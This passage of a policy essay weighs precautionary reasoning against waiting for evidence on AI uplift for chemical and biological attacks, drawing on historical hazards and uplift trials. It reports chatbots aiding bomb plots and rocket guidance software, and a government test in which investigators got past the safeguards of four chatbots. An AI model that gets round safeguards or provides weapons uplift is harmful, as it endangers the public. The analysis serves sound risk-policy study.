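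Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replies that the trade-off principle assumes what Peterson needs to prove, since the whole idea of precaution is that ordinary benefits cannot compensate for some outcomes. Peterson stood by his result in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since made it much harder to avoid. Stewart shows that the conflict arises if, for even one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, it is acceptable to choose the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. Most people could think of such a pair. For example, they might accept a somewhat higher chance of a nuclear accident to keep the hospitals running.

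I think the best way out for defenders of precaution is to give up on a rule that applies everywhere.

Gardiner's requirement that there be little to gain already excludes the cases where a better result would be worth a higher chance of catastrophe. Stewart explores a similar idea, in which people weigh costs and benefits first and turn to precaution only if that doesn't settle the choice. Peterson himself allows that the precautionary principle may guide beliefs or set procedures. His theorem is therefore a good reason to limit precaution, but not to abandon it.

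### Ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and four co-authors worry that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning is irrational for some risks. They reserve precaution for *ruin*, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, and accept ordinary risk management for harm that stays local.

The argument for precaution is that even a small risk of ruin accumulates when it is repeated. If an activity has a chance p of causing ruin each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A yearly chance of 0.1% becomes about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. The benefits from the good years, however large, are no use after ruin.

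The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the yearly chance never falls. If better defences cut that chance by 10% every year, the total chance of ruin can never exceed 1%, however long the activity goes on. The argument also applies to any chance above zero, and refusing a technology may carry a chance of ruin too. Taleb and his co-authors therefore need a threshold of plausibility, like anyone else. Their case against genetically modified crops is weak on this point, because it is hard to see how the crops would cause global ruin. Their distinction between harm that spreads and harm that stays local is more useful than their formula.

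### Mere possibilities

Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who writes on climate uncertainty, notes that scholars of precaution seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility rather than a far-fetched fantasy. They find it harder to say how to tell the two apart.

When a claim rests only on the fact that nobody can rule it out, Hansson suggests looking for an equally plausible possibility that points the other way before acting on it. For example, a chatbot might give a poisoner the missing idea, but it could also help a doctor recognise a poisoning in time. Without evidence for either possibility, neither is a reason to act. If there is evidence for one of them, the argument no longer depends on a mere possibility, and people can discuss how good the evidence is.

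The test rules out many bad arguments on both sides, but equally plausible possibilities can have very different stakes. The benefit of one more correct diagnosis, for example, would not offset the harm of one more pandemic. An opposite possibility cancels the first only if it is comparable in size as well as plausibility, and judging either takes some knowledge of the subject.

### Acting without reliable numbers

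Even a realistic threat may have no reliable probability estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of unreliable estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. Forecasters can justify an estimate with past cases or a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Extinction by AI has neither, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement.

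Those judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. Track records don't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if a forecaster never gave a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events, it could take about a hundred million forecasts to detect the error under a common scoring rule.

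They also argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. In their view, governments should instead choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, comes closer to a pure waiting policy. He would give existential risks priority once "the danger is shown to be of sufficient magnitude".

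Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that regulators have long acted without precise numbers, for example on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He says Narayanan and Kapoor's principle about reasonable disagreement would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He also thinks people can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the chances of three steps: that someone builds an AI far more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with ours, and that a species in that position dies out. Each step has some precedent. Because most AI experts in one survey put the risk at 10% or more, he recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case.

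Tokson is right on the general point, because a regulator who refused to act without a reliable probability would have to ignore most new hazards. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and it needs the same scrutiny.

But his positive case has gaps. Multiplying estimates multiplies their errors, so if each of the three parts could be wrong by a factor of 3, the total could be wrong by a factor of 27. He also moves from uncertainty and possible catastrophe to maximin without showing that society would give up little by being cautious, which maximin requires. That condition is the most doubtful one for AI, because people expect its benefits to be large.

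The risk from weapons uplift is easier to estimate than the risk of extinction, because chemical and biological attacks have happened and researchers can test whether a model helps a novice. Natural epidemics also show how much harm a contagious agent can do. The number of people who would attempt an attack is the least certain part of the estimate, since attacks with contagious agents are so rare. A regulator can reasonably say that one model poses more risk than another, or that a safeguard reduces the risk, without knowing whether the yearly chance of an attack is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

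### Chemical weapons, contagious agents and mirror life

*Mirror life* is a case in which nearly every condition for precaution holds. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 co-authors warned that mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences that people, animals and plants have against infection, and might spread through ecosystems without natural enemies. They thought such bacteria were at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of these scientists, including Adamala, had been working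 towards mirror cells themselves.

The table applies Gardiner's conditions and Steel's tests to this case and to the two kinds of uplift.

| | Chemical uplift | Biological uplift (contagious agents) | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities unknown | Partly | Largely | Almost entirely |
| Little to gain by taking the risk | Only if the precaution is narrow | Only if the precaution is narrow | Yes |
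| Unacceptable worst case | Terrible but limited | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic threat | Yes | Yes, though experts dispute how large | Plausible but untested |
| Precautions that pass Steel's consistency test | Safeguards, but not a broad ban | Safeguards and delayed open-weight release, but not a broad ban | A ban on creating mirror organisms |

Chemical uplift doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions. An attack could kill many people, but the death toll would be limited, and society has a great deal to gain from the models that might help an attacker. Weighing expected harms and benefits in the ordinary way suits this case better than maximin. Steel's tests still allow some precaution. If the safety target is to prevent any event that kills hundreds of people, a broad ban on capable models might itself cause hundreds of deaths by delaying new medicines, so the rule used to justify the ban would also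 count against it. A filter that blocks requests for help with chemical weapons carries no comparable danger, and it also costs less.

Mirror life is at the other extreme. Society would lose little by never making a mirror bacterium, because most of the expected benefits, such as longer-lasting drugs, come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. No equally plausible catastrophe would follow from leaving mirror bacteria unmade, so the warning also passes Hansson's test. The recommendation puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead, as Wingspread does, but it applies to one narrow project with an extreme worst case.

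The best objection is that if nobody may build the organism, scientists might never get the evidence of safety they ask for, and the restriction would become permanent. In the two-period model, that is a serious drawback. But here the loss in each period is small, and researchers can learn something about the danger from mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

Biological uplift from contagious agents has a worst case more like that of mirror life, but the precaution would restrict a tool that millions of people use for other things. A broad ban on the models fails Steel's consistency test even if the safety target is preventing pandemics, because the same models may help scientists stop a natural one. Filters and careful testing pass easily. Delaying the open-weight release of the most capable models also passes, because vaccine researchers could still use them through a company's service.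 Filters can't replace this delay, since users can remove them once the weights are released.

It is more doubtful that a delay meets Gardiner's conditions. Someone who fears dependence on a few AI companies will deny that society gives up little by waiting, and maximin provides no grounds for rejecting that objection. Under Steel's approach, the length and breadth of the delay depend on the evidence. A delay of a few months for testing would require only a plausible route from the model to an attack, while an indefinite ban on release would require good evidence that the model helps people with the steps that now stop them from carrying one out.

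## How late evidence of harm arrives, and how often early alarms were false

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the four years since, no public report has described anyone using a language model to carry out a mass attack with a chemical or biological weapon. This record gives some support to people who favour waiting.

### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n years is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn equals ln 20, or about 3. So n years without an attack exclude, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n a year. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and doctors use it to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that have not appeared in a trial.

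Four years without an attack rule out only rates above about 0.75 attacks a year. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year would take about 300 years without an attack.

| True rate of attacks a year | Chance of four years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 37% |
| 0.10 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 96% |

Someone who initially thought annual risks of 1% and 10% were equally likely should now favour 1% by only 59 to 41. Mass attacks of this kind by private groups were very rare before language models existed, so a rate of 0.75 a year would have been an enormous change. The quiet years show that AI has not already made such attacks that frequent, but few people claimed it had.

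Short accident-free records have misled engineers before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite this record as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%. The whole shuttle fleet had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which lowers that limit to about 12%. NASA managers put the odds of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. By the time the fleet retired, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

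The rule also applies only if the rate stays constant. Suppose instead that the rate doubles each year because models improve and more people use them. Four years without an attack then count as only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 years at this year's rate, a little under two, and the limit on this year's rate rises to 1.6 attacks. Including earlier years without an attack would never bring the sum to 2, so the limit would stay above 1.5.

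The doubling is invented, but the technology has changed a great deal in four years. An article in War on the Rocks, by a researcher who uses AI to engineer biological molecules, reports that about one in a thousand designs for proteins that bind to a target worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. Those designs came from specialised tools, but chatbots have changed too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that tests clearly placed its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. Most of the quiet years therefore involved models that, by their developer's account, could not have helped such a user much.

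A lack of reported AI-assisted attacks would be stronger evidence of low risk if many people had tried to carry one out and all had failed. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the number of attacks.

### Attempts on the public record

By late November 2026, investigators had publicly said that AI helped in several bombings and bomb plots. They do not appear to have said so about any attack or foiled attack with a biological weapon, or with a chemical weapon meant to kill many people.

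The explosives cases are the best documented. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May a car bomb damaged a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber and injuring four people. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that records from an AI chat application show the bomber had researched how to make powerful explosions. Federal authorities charged a second man with helping to supply the chemicals. In July a grand jury in New York indicted a man who had allegedly built seven bombs and left five of them on a rooftop in Manhattan. Anews' *Man accused of using AI to build bombs, planned Manhattan attacks* (2025) reports that, according to the authorities, he admitted learning from AI tools, which he called "easier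 than buying gunpowder".

These cases show that people planning violence consult chatbots, but not that chatbots provide uplift, because people were making bombs long before AI. The Palm Springs bomber also had a supplier, whom a chatbot could not have replaced.

The poisoning cases are weaker, and each concerns a single victim. Instapundit's *COVID scientist accused of using ChatGPT in alleged poisoning plot against rival* quotes a news report that Wisconsin prosecutors accuse a laboratory scientist, who handled toxic chemicals for a living, of poisoning a colleague after asking ChatGPT what amounts of certain chemicals were harmful. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a North Carolina man claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used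 ChatGPT to try and poison husband*.

Some people want to poison strangers. In September 2026, federal prosecutors charged a 21-year-old man from Pennsylvania who had allegedly told an online contact that he was "trying to find ways to synthesize" poisons to put in food at synagogues. Tress reports in *ISIS supporter in Pennsylvania sought to poison synagogue food* that the man was buying ammunition by the time the FBI confronted him, and that agents found rifle magazines in his hotel room. If the allegations are true, he wanted a chemical weapon but went looking for a gun, perhaps because a gun was easier to get. Better technical help might make chemical weapons easier to get.

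The most detailed public evidence on biology comes from one company, Anthropic. It described five cases in which scientists, some with links to state or military institutions, used its Claude models for research that could also support weapons, such as making a virus spread more easily or redesigning toxins. The scientists concealed where they were or got access through resellers. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. In one case, its filters had limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. A review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says it does not read the cases as a sign that an attack is near.

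The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. This is probably the clearest documented case of AI helping to engineer a military weapon, but the weapon was conventional.

People often confuse attempts with two other kinds of evidence, suspicious questions and official tests. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, found that users had asked several companies' chatbots how to make biological weapons, and that ChatGPT had sometimes given instructions. People familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether the users meant it or were testing the software. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran its own test, in which investigators posed as attackers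 planning a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. They got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots in under 12 hours each and judged the resulting plans largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). GAO made no controlled comparison with ordinary internet searches, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) points out. The test is good evidence that safeguards fail, but it didn't measure how many people want to get past them.

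Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public case of a more futuristic fear, an AI agent starting a weapons project by itself.

Public evidence of misuse is also scarce partly because companies do not always disclose what they find. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. OpenAI banned the users the Journal described but did not alert the authorities, and no federal law required it to. Even an actual attack can take time to recognise. In 1984 members of a religious commune contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, and made 751 people ill. Investigators took about a year to establish that the outbreak was deliberate.

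Scott Alexander's case for waiting depended on a small AI-assisted attack alarming governments into banning open-weight models. AI reportedly helped with the small bombings of 2025, and no such ban followed. The bombings suggest that a minor attack can happen without changing much, but they don't refute Alexander, because he was writing about bioterrorism and nothing ties these bombers to open-weight models.

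### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits often depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission that studied the motor car in its early years and thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

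This adds a mechanism to the evidence dilemma, because wide use produces both the evidence and the dependence that makes it hard to act on. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options that are easy to correct and in which mistakes show up quickly, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. In the two-period model, this means keeping both i and r low.

Neither half of the dilemma always holds. Control can remain possible after a technology has spread, as it did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists credibly warned about them in 1974, governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and industry found substitutes. An AI company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although this gets harder commercially as other businesses come to depend on the model.

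Early knowledge of harm is also more common than the dilemma implies. For some of the worst hazards of the twentieth century, someone described the harm early on, but governments did little for decades.

### Harms that waited for proof

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the best-known collection of such cases. Its first volume, published in 2001, covers 14 hazards. It dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers. In 1930, a government study found lung disease in two-thirds of the long-serving workers it examined. Britain then introduced dust controls but enforced them poorly, and it did not ban all forms of asbestos until 1999.

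Asbestos cancers can take several decades to appear, so people went on dying long after exposure fell. One estimate in the volume put future deaths in the European Union at 250,000 to 400,000 over 35 years. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch study, a ban in 1965, when the link to one of these cancers had become plausible, would have meant about 34,000 fewer victims there.

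An inspector's observations in 1898 would have justified ventilation and a proper survey of workers' health, but not a worldwide ban. If a cheaper remedy needs less evidence, as Randall holds, the mistake was to go decades without taking these steps, long before a ban came into question.

With leaded petrol, the authorities did pause and investigate. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery making the additive. The manufacturer suspended sales the next year, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee, which examined 252 men over a few months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use might produce conditions quite unlike those it had studied and asked for continued research at public expense. Congress did not fund that research, and for the next four decades industry-funded scientists did most of it.

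The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme says the global phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. That figure comes from a model and could be well off, but even far fewer deaths would be terrible. Herbert Needleman and David Gee tell the story in the second volume of *Late lessons*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013.

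The committee's result was probably accurate for the men it examined. But others misused this short study of limited exposure by treating it as an answer about decades of exposure for everyone. Regulators can misuse a negative result from a trial of an AI model in the same way if they keep citing it after the model has been replaced.

The tobacco industry kept demanding more proof after evidence of harm had arrived. Studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1954 the American tobacco companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers, disputing the link and promising more research. The Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. A year later a cancer doctor told Congress that "we should take no action" without "reasonably positive evidence", in testimony that Casper and colleagues quote. An executive at the tobacco company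 Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that doubt was the industry's product. Smoking killed more than 20 million Americans between 1964 and 2014, by the Surgeon General's later count.

Casper and colleagues print the 1965 testimony beside Lofgren's letter about SB 1047 and a 1990 paper against climate action, with the subjects blanked out, and invite readers to guess which is which. It is hard to tell, but the similarity alone doesn't show that any of the three was wrong, because the same words would be sensible about a hazard for which the evidence really was weak. The doctor who testified in 1965 was wrong because of what researchers had already found by then, and readers can't consider that evidence when the subject is blanked out.

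Some of the delay in such cases had causes other than money. *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, also blames scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that an exposure causes harm. That standard makes sense for a textbook, but a regulator can reasonably require better ventilation on weaker evidence.

### Alarms that turned out to be false

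In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which critics of precaution say governments acted against risks that were tiny or did not exist. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing regulators, and concluded that very few were genuine. In many, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. In others, the government had never regulated the supposed hazard, or the critics were objecting that one risk had replaced another.

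Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count four genuine false alarms among the 88 cases: the American swine flu programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Regulators acted against saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but later research showed that the mechanism did not apply to people. The swine flu programme did more damage. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a rare form of paralysis in roughly one in 100,000 of them.

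The review is a useful check on critics who list many scares without investigating them. But its authors favour precaution, and they decided which cases counted. An unsettled case also doesn't show that the alarm was justified. If a government bans something harmless and research on it stops, the question may never be settled, in which case the mistake won't be counted as a false alarm.

Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, is harder to classify. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments because they feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health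 turned these measures into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, after tests and experience had made the original fears look exaggerated. By the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions.

Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA research, and James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter that called for a pause. But the full pause lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments, so it gave up little. The clean record since then is also far stronger evidence of safety than four years without a disaster traced to chatbots. Laboratories have done a vast number of these experiments, most of them since the rules loosened, and with that many trials the rule of three puts a very low upper limit on the risk per experiment.

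Asilomar is the best counterexample to the fear that temporary limits never go away, because r was close to zero there. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because the people who proposed the restrictions wanted to do the experiments themselves and the agency could change its guidelines without a vote in Congress.

Drug regulation shows what happens when a burden of proof becomes permanent. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had kept the drug off the market by asking for more safety data before anyone knew of the defects. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that also made companies prove that new drugs work. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs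 had fallen from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards, and he attributed essentially all of the fall to the law. He estimated that patients lost far more from missing and delayed drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones, a net loss comparable to a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug purchases.

Peltzman probably attributed too much of the decline in pharmaceutical innovation to the law. Later economists compared the United States with Britain and found that innovation had also declined in Britain, though less steeply. That still leaves a sizeable loss from regulation, which nobody could have found by looking for victims, because patients who die waiting for a delayed drug don't know that it would have existed.

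After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuel, electricity prices rose, and people used less heating. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate that this caused about 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in cities with about 28% of Japan's population, which would mean roughly 4,500 nationwide. They conclude that the shutdown killed more people than the accident.

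No policy adopted after the accident could have prevented it, so the shutdown should instead be weighed against the accidents that the other reactors might have had if they had kept running. There would probably have been few of these in a few years of operation, and the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, so the criticism of the shutdown still looks right. The shutdown was also a reaction to a disaster, which makes it closer to the panicked ban that Alexander expects than to precaution against an unseen harm.

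An early warning about the Fukushima nuclear plant also proved correct. In 2008 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, far above the height it had planned for. Managers asked for further study, and the tsunami that struck three years later was about as high as the company had calculated.

### What lists of cases can show

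Both sides choose their cases by outcome. The European Environment Agency acknowledged that its first volume had not covered false alarms and that most of its cases are "false negatives", in which people had warnings and did nothing. Slides about the 2013 volume from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) list the questions each case study had to answer, the first being when the first plausible early warning came. Cases selected this way can show that disasters often have warnings, but they can't tell a regulator who has just received a warning how likely it is to lead to disaster.

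Nobody has listed all the early warnings in some field and followed each one to its outcome, which would be necessary to estimate the share that were false. Collections of disasters that followed ignored warnings can't provide that estimate. If scientists had issued 1,000 early warnings in the last century, an author could pick the same 30 disasters whether 500 of the warnings were right or only 50. The count of four genuine false alarms out of 88 has a similar defect, because the 88 are the cases that critics happened to complain about.

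Even knowing that share would not be enough to decide what to do, because p·H also depends on the size of the harm. If a disaster would do 60 times as much damage as the restriction, acting on every warning makes sense even if 95% of them are false. But it doesn't make sense when the disaster would do only 1.5 times as much damage, even if half of the warnings are right.

The cases missing from the record do not cancel out neatly either. Successful precautions tend to be missing because nobody can identify the people who would have fallen ill without them. Unnecessary precautions are also missing when the loss they caused is a drug that no one developed.

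The cases are more useful for showing how delay happens. In a new dispute, a regulator can look for a narrow study like the lead committee's or a moving standard like the tobacco industry's without knowing how common either is. Asilomar shows that a profession can restrict itself and then loosen the rules as it learns, even if most would not.

Evidence about asbestos, lead and tobacco came late because the diseases developed slowly, though a good survey of exposed people could have found the harm decades sooner. With AI-assisted chemical and biological attacks, evidence may come late because attacks are rare. A survey of users who have never attacked anyone would miss the danger however early the survey began, so researchers have to test what a model would enable a person to do.

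## What trials of chemical and biological uplift have measured

Researchers who run uplift trials often report the success rate of the group with an AI model divided by that of the group with only the internet. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people with the model succeeded twice as often. Because luck affects who succeeds, careful researchers also report an interval, the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

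Under the waiting policy, people who want a restriction have to show that the model helps, so a regulator looks at the lower end of the interval. If the lower end is below 1, the model may have made no difference, and the regulator doesn't restrict it. People who think developers should have to show that their models are safe look at the upper end, which is the largest uplift the trial didn't rule out. A small trial produces a wide interval, so it tends to go against whichever side has the burden of proof.

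### January 2024

Two trials published in January 2024 both found little uplift. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited teams to play attackers for *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counts 15 teams of three people. Each team planned how to use biology to cause one of four harmful outcomes. All the teams had internet access, and in each scenario two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one. Judges rated how workable the plans were, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the ratings.

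RAND concluded that using the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. This wording is careful, since a trial with eight chatbot teams could have detected only a very large effect. But the result was also reported more strongly, as showing that language models "do not increase the risk". Walsh thinks this may be an overstatement, because the teams only wrote plans.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions. Each person had up to five hours to answer five questions about different stages of making a biological weapon. Graders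 marked each answer out of 10 without knowing which group it came from.

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants the trial could detect only very large effects. It also said it did not know how large a gain would have to be to matter.

A regulator following the waiting policy would have left GPT-4 alone that month. Nothing published since suggests that this would have been a mistake.

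### ITIF's lesson

*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues from the two trials that early rules would have held back innovation without making anyone safer. In 2023 experts had warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism far easier, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for regulation, and some people wanted to ban open-source language models. According to ITIF, researchers then studied the question properly and concluded that the models did not significantly help attackers. ITIF recommends that policymakers avoid "knee-jerk reactions" and strengthen biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

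ITIF has a point about 2023. A ban on that year's open models would have deprived many people of a useful tool, and nobody has shown that those models could help someone make a weapon. In terms of the two-period model, the probability of danger was low and a ban might have been hard to repeal.

But the article treats two small trials that found no significant effect as if they had shown that there was no effect. It also generalises from the models of 2023 to all language models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned Congress about what AI might do "in the next few years", and a trial of GPT-4 could not refute a warning about future models. OpenAI itself wrote that future systems might give malicious users sizeable help. In much the same way, people misused the results of the American committee that examined workers exposed to leaded petrol in 1925.

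### Spring 2025

In April 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and several collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts took parts of the test and averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

Each question lists several statements, and people get no credit unless they pick out exactly the true ones. Virologists could therefore score 22% even if they judged most of the statements correctly. The same rule applied to o3, so its score can be compared with theirs.

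The test didn't involve people using a model, so a regulator waiting for measured uplift would have dismissed it. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers behind the largest laboratory trial, explains in a post for the AI evaluation non-profit METR (2026) that companies could use scores on such tests to help rule out danger while models did worse than experts. Once models outperform the experts, the scores no longer rule out danger, but they don't show that the models are dangerous either. Such a test can support a decision not to restrict a model, but a regulator waiting for measured uplift could never use it to justify a restriction.

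In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of a small trial in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. People had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of the model that had no safeguards. Each group had roughly eight to ten people. The internet group's plans earned about 25% of the available marks and the Opus 4 group's about 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Both averages were uncertain by about 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher.

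A regulator waiting for strong evidence would still have done nothing in May 2025, because the trial was tiny, Anthropic had tested its own product, and the participants wrote plans instead of making anything. If the regulator had accepted weaker evidence, it might have acted, as Anthropic did when it released the model with extra safeguards.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

One possible objection to these studies is that writing about biology is easier than doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work directly. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The developers'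 safety filters were switched off.

The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use, and they could try as often as they liked. The scientists who checked their work did not know which group it came from.

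Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task. The last row of the table shows what experts and skilled forecasters had predicted for the core tasks.

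| Task | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Forecast for all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In a second analysis limited to people who attended nearly every session, the AI group did significantly better at growing cells, 80% against 63%. That is one significant result among several comparisons, so it could have arisen by chance.

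Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few for a precise comparison. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have done better than the other. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore made a second estimate with a statistical model that combines the data from all five tasks. It suggests that AI help makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. Combining the tasks makes good use of scarce data, but the estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers chose the method after seeing the results.

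Another measure suggests a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps and counted how many people got past each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the last step in assembling DNA. The steps are not independent, because people who get past one are more likely to get past the next, but the models do seem to have helped people start and keep going.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the models came to think the models helped less, while participants without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single model.

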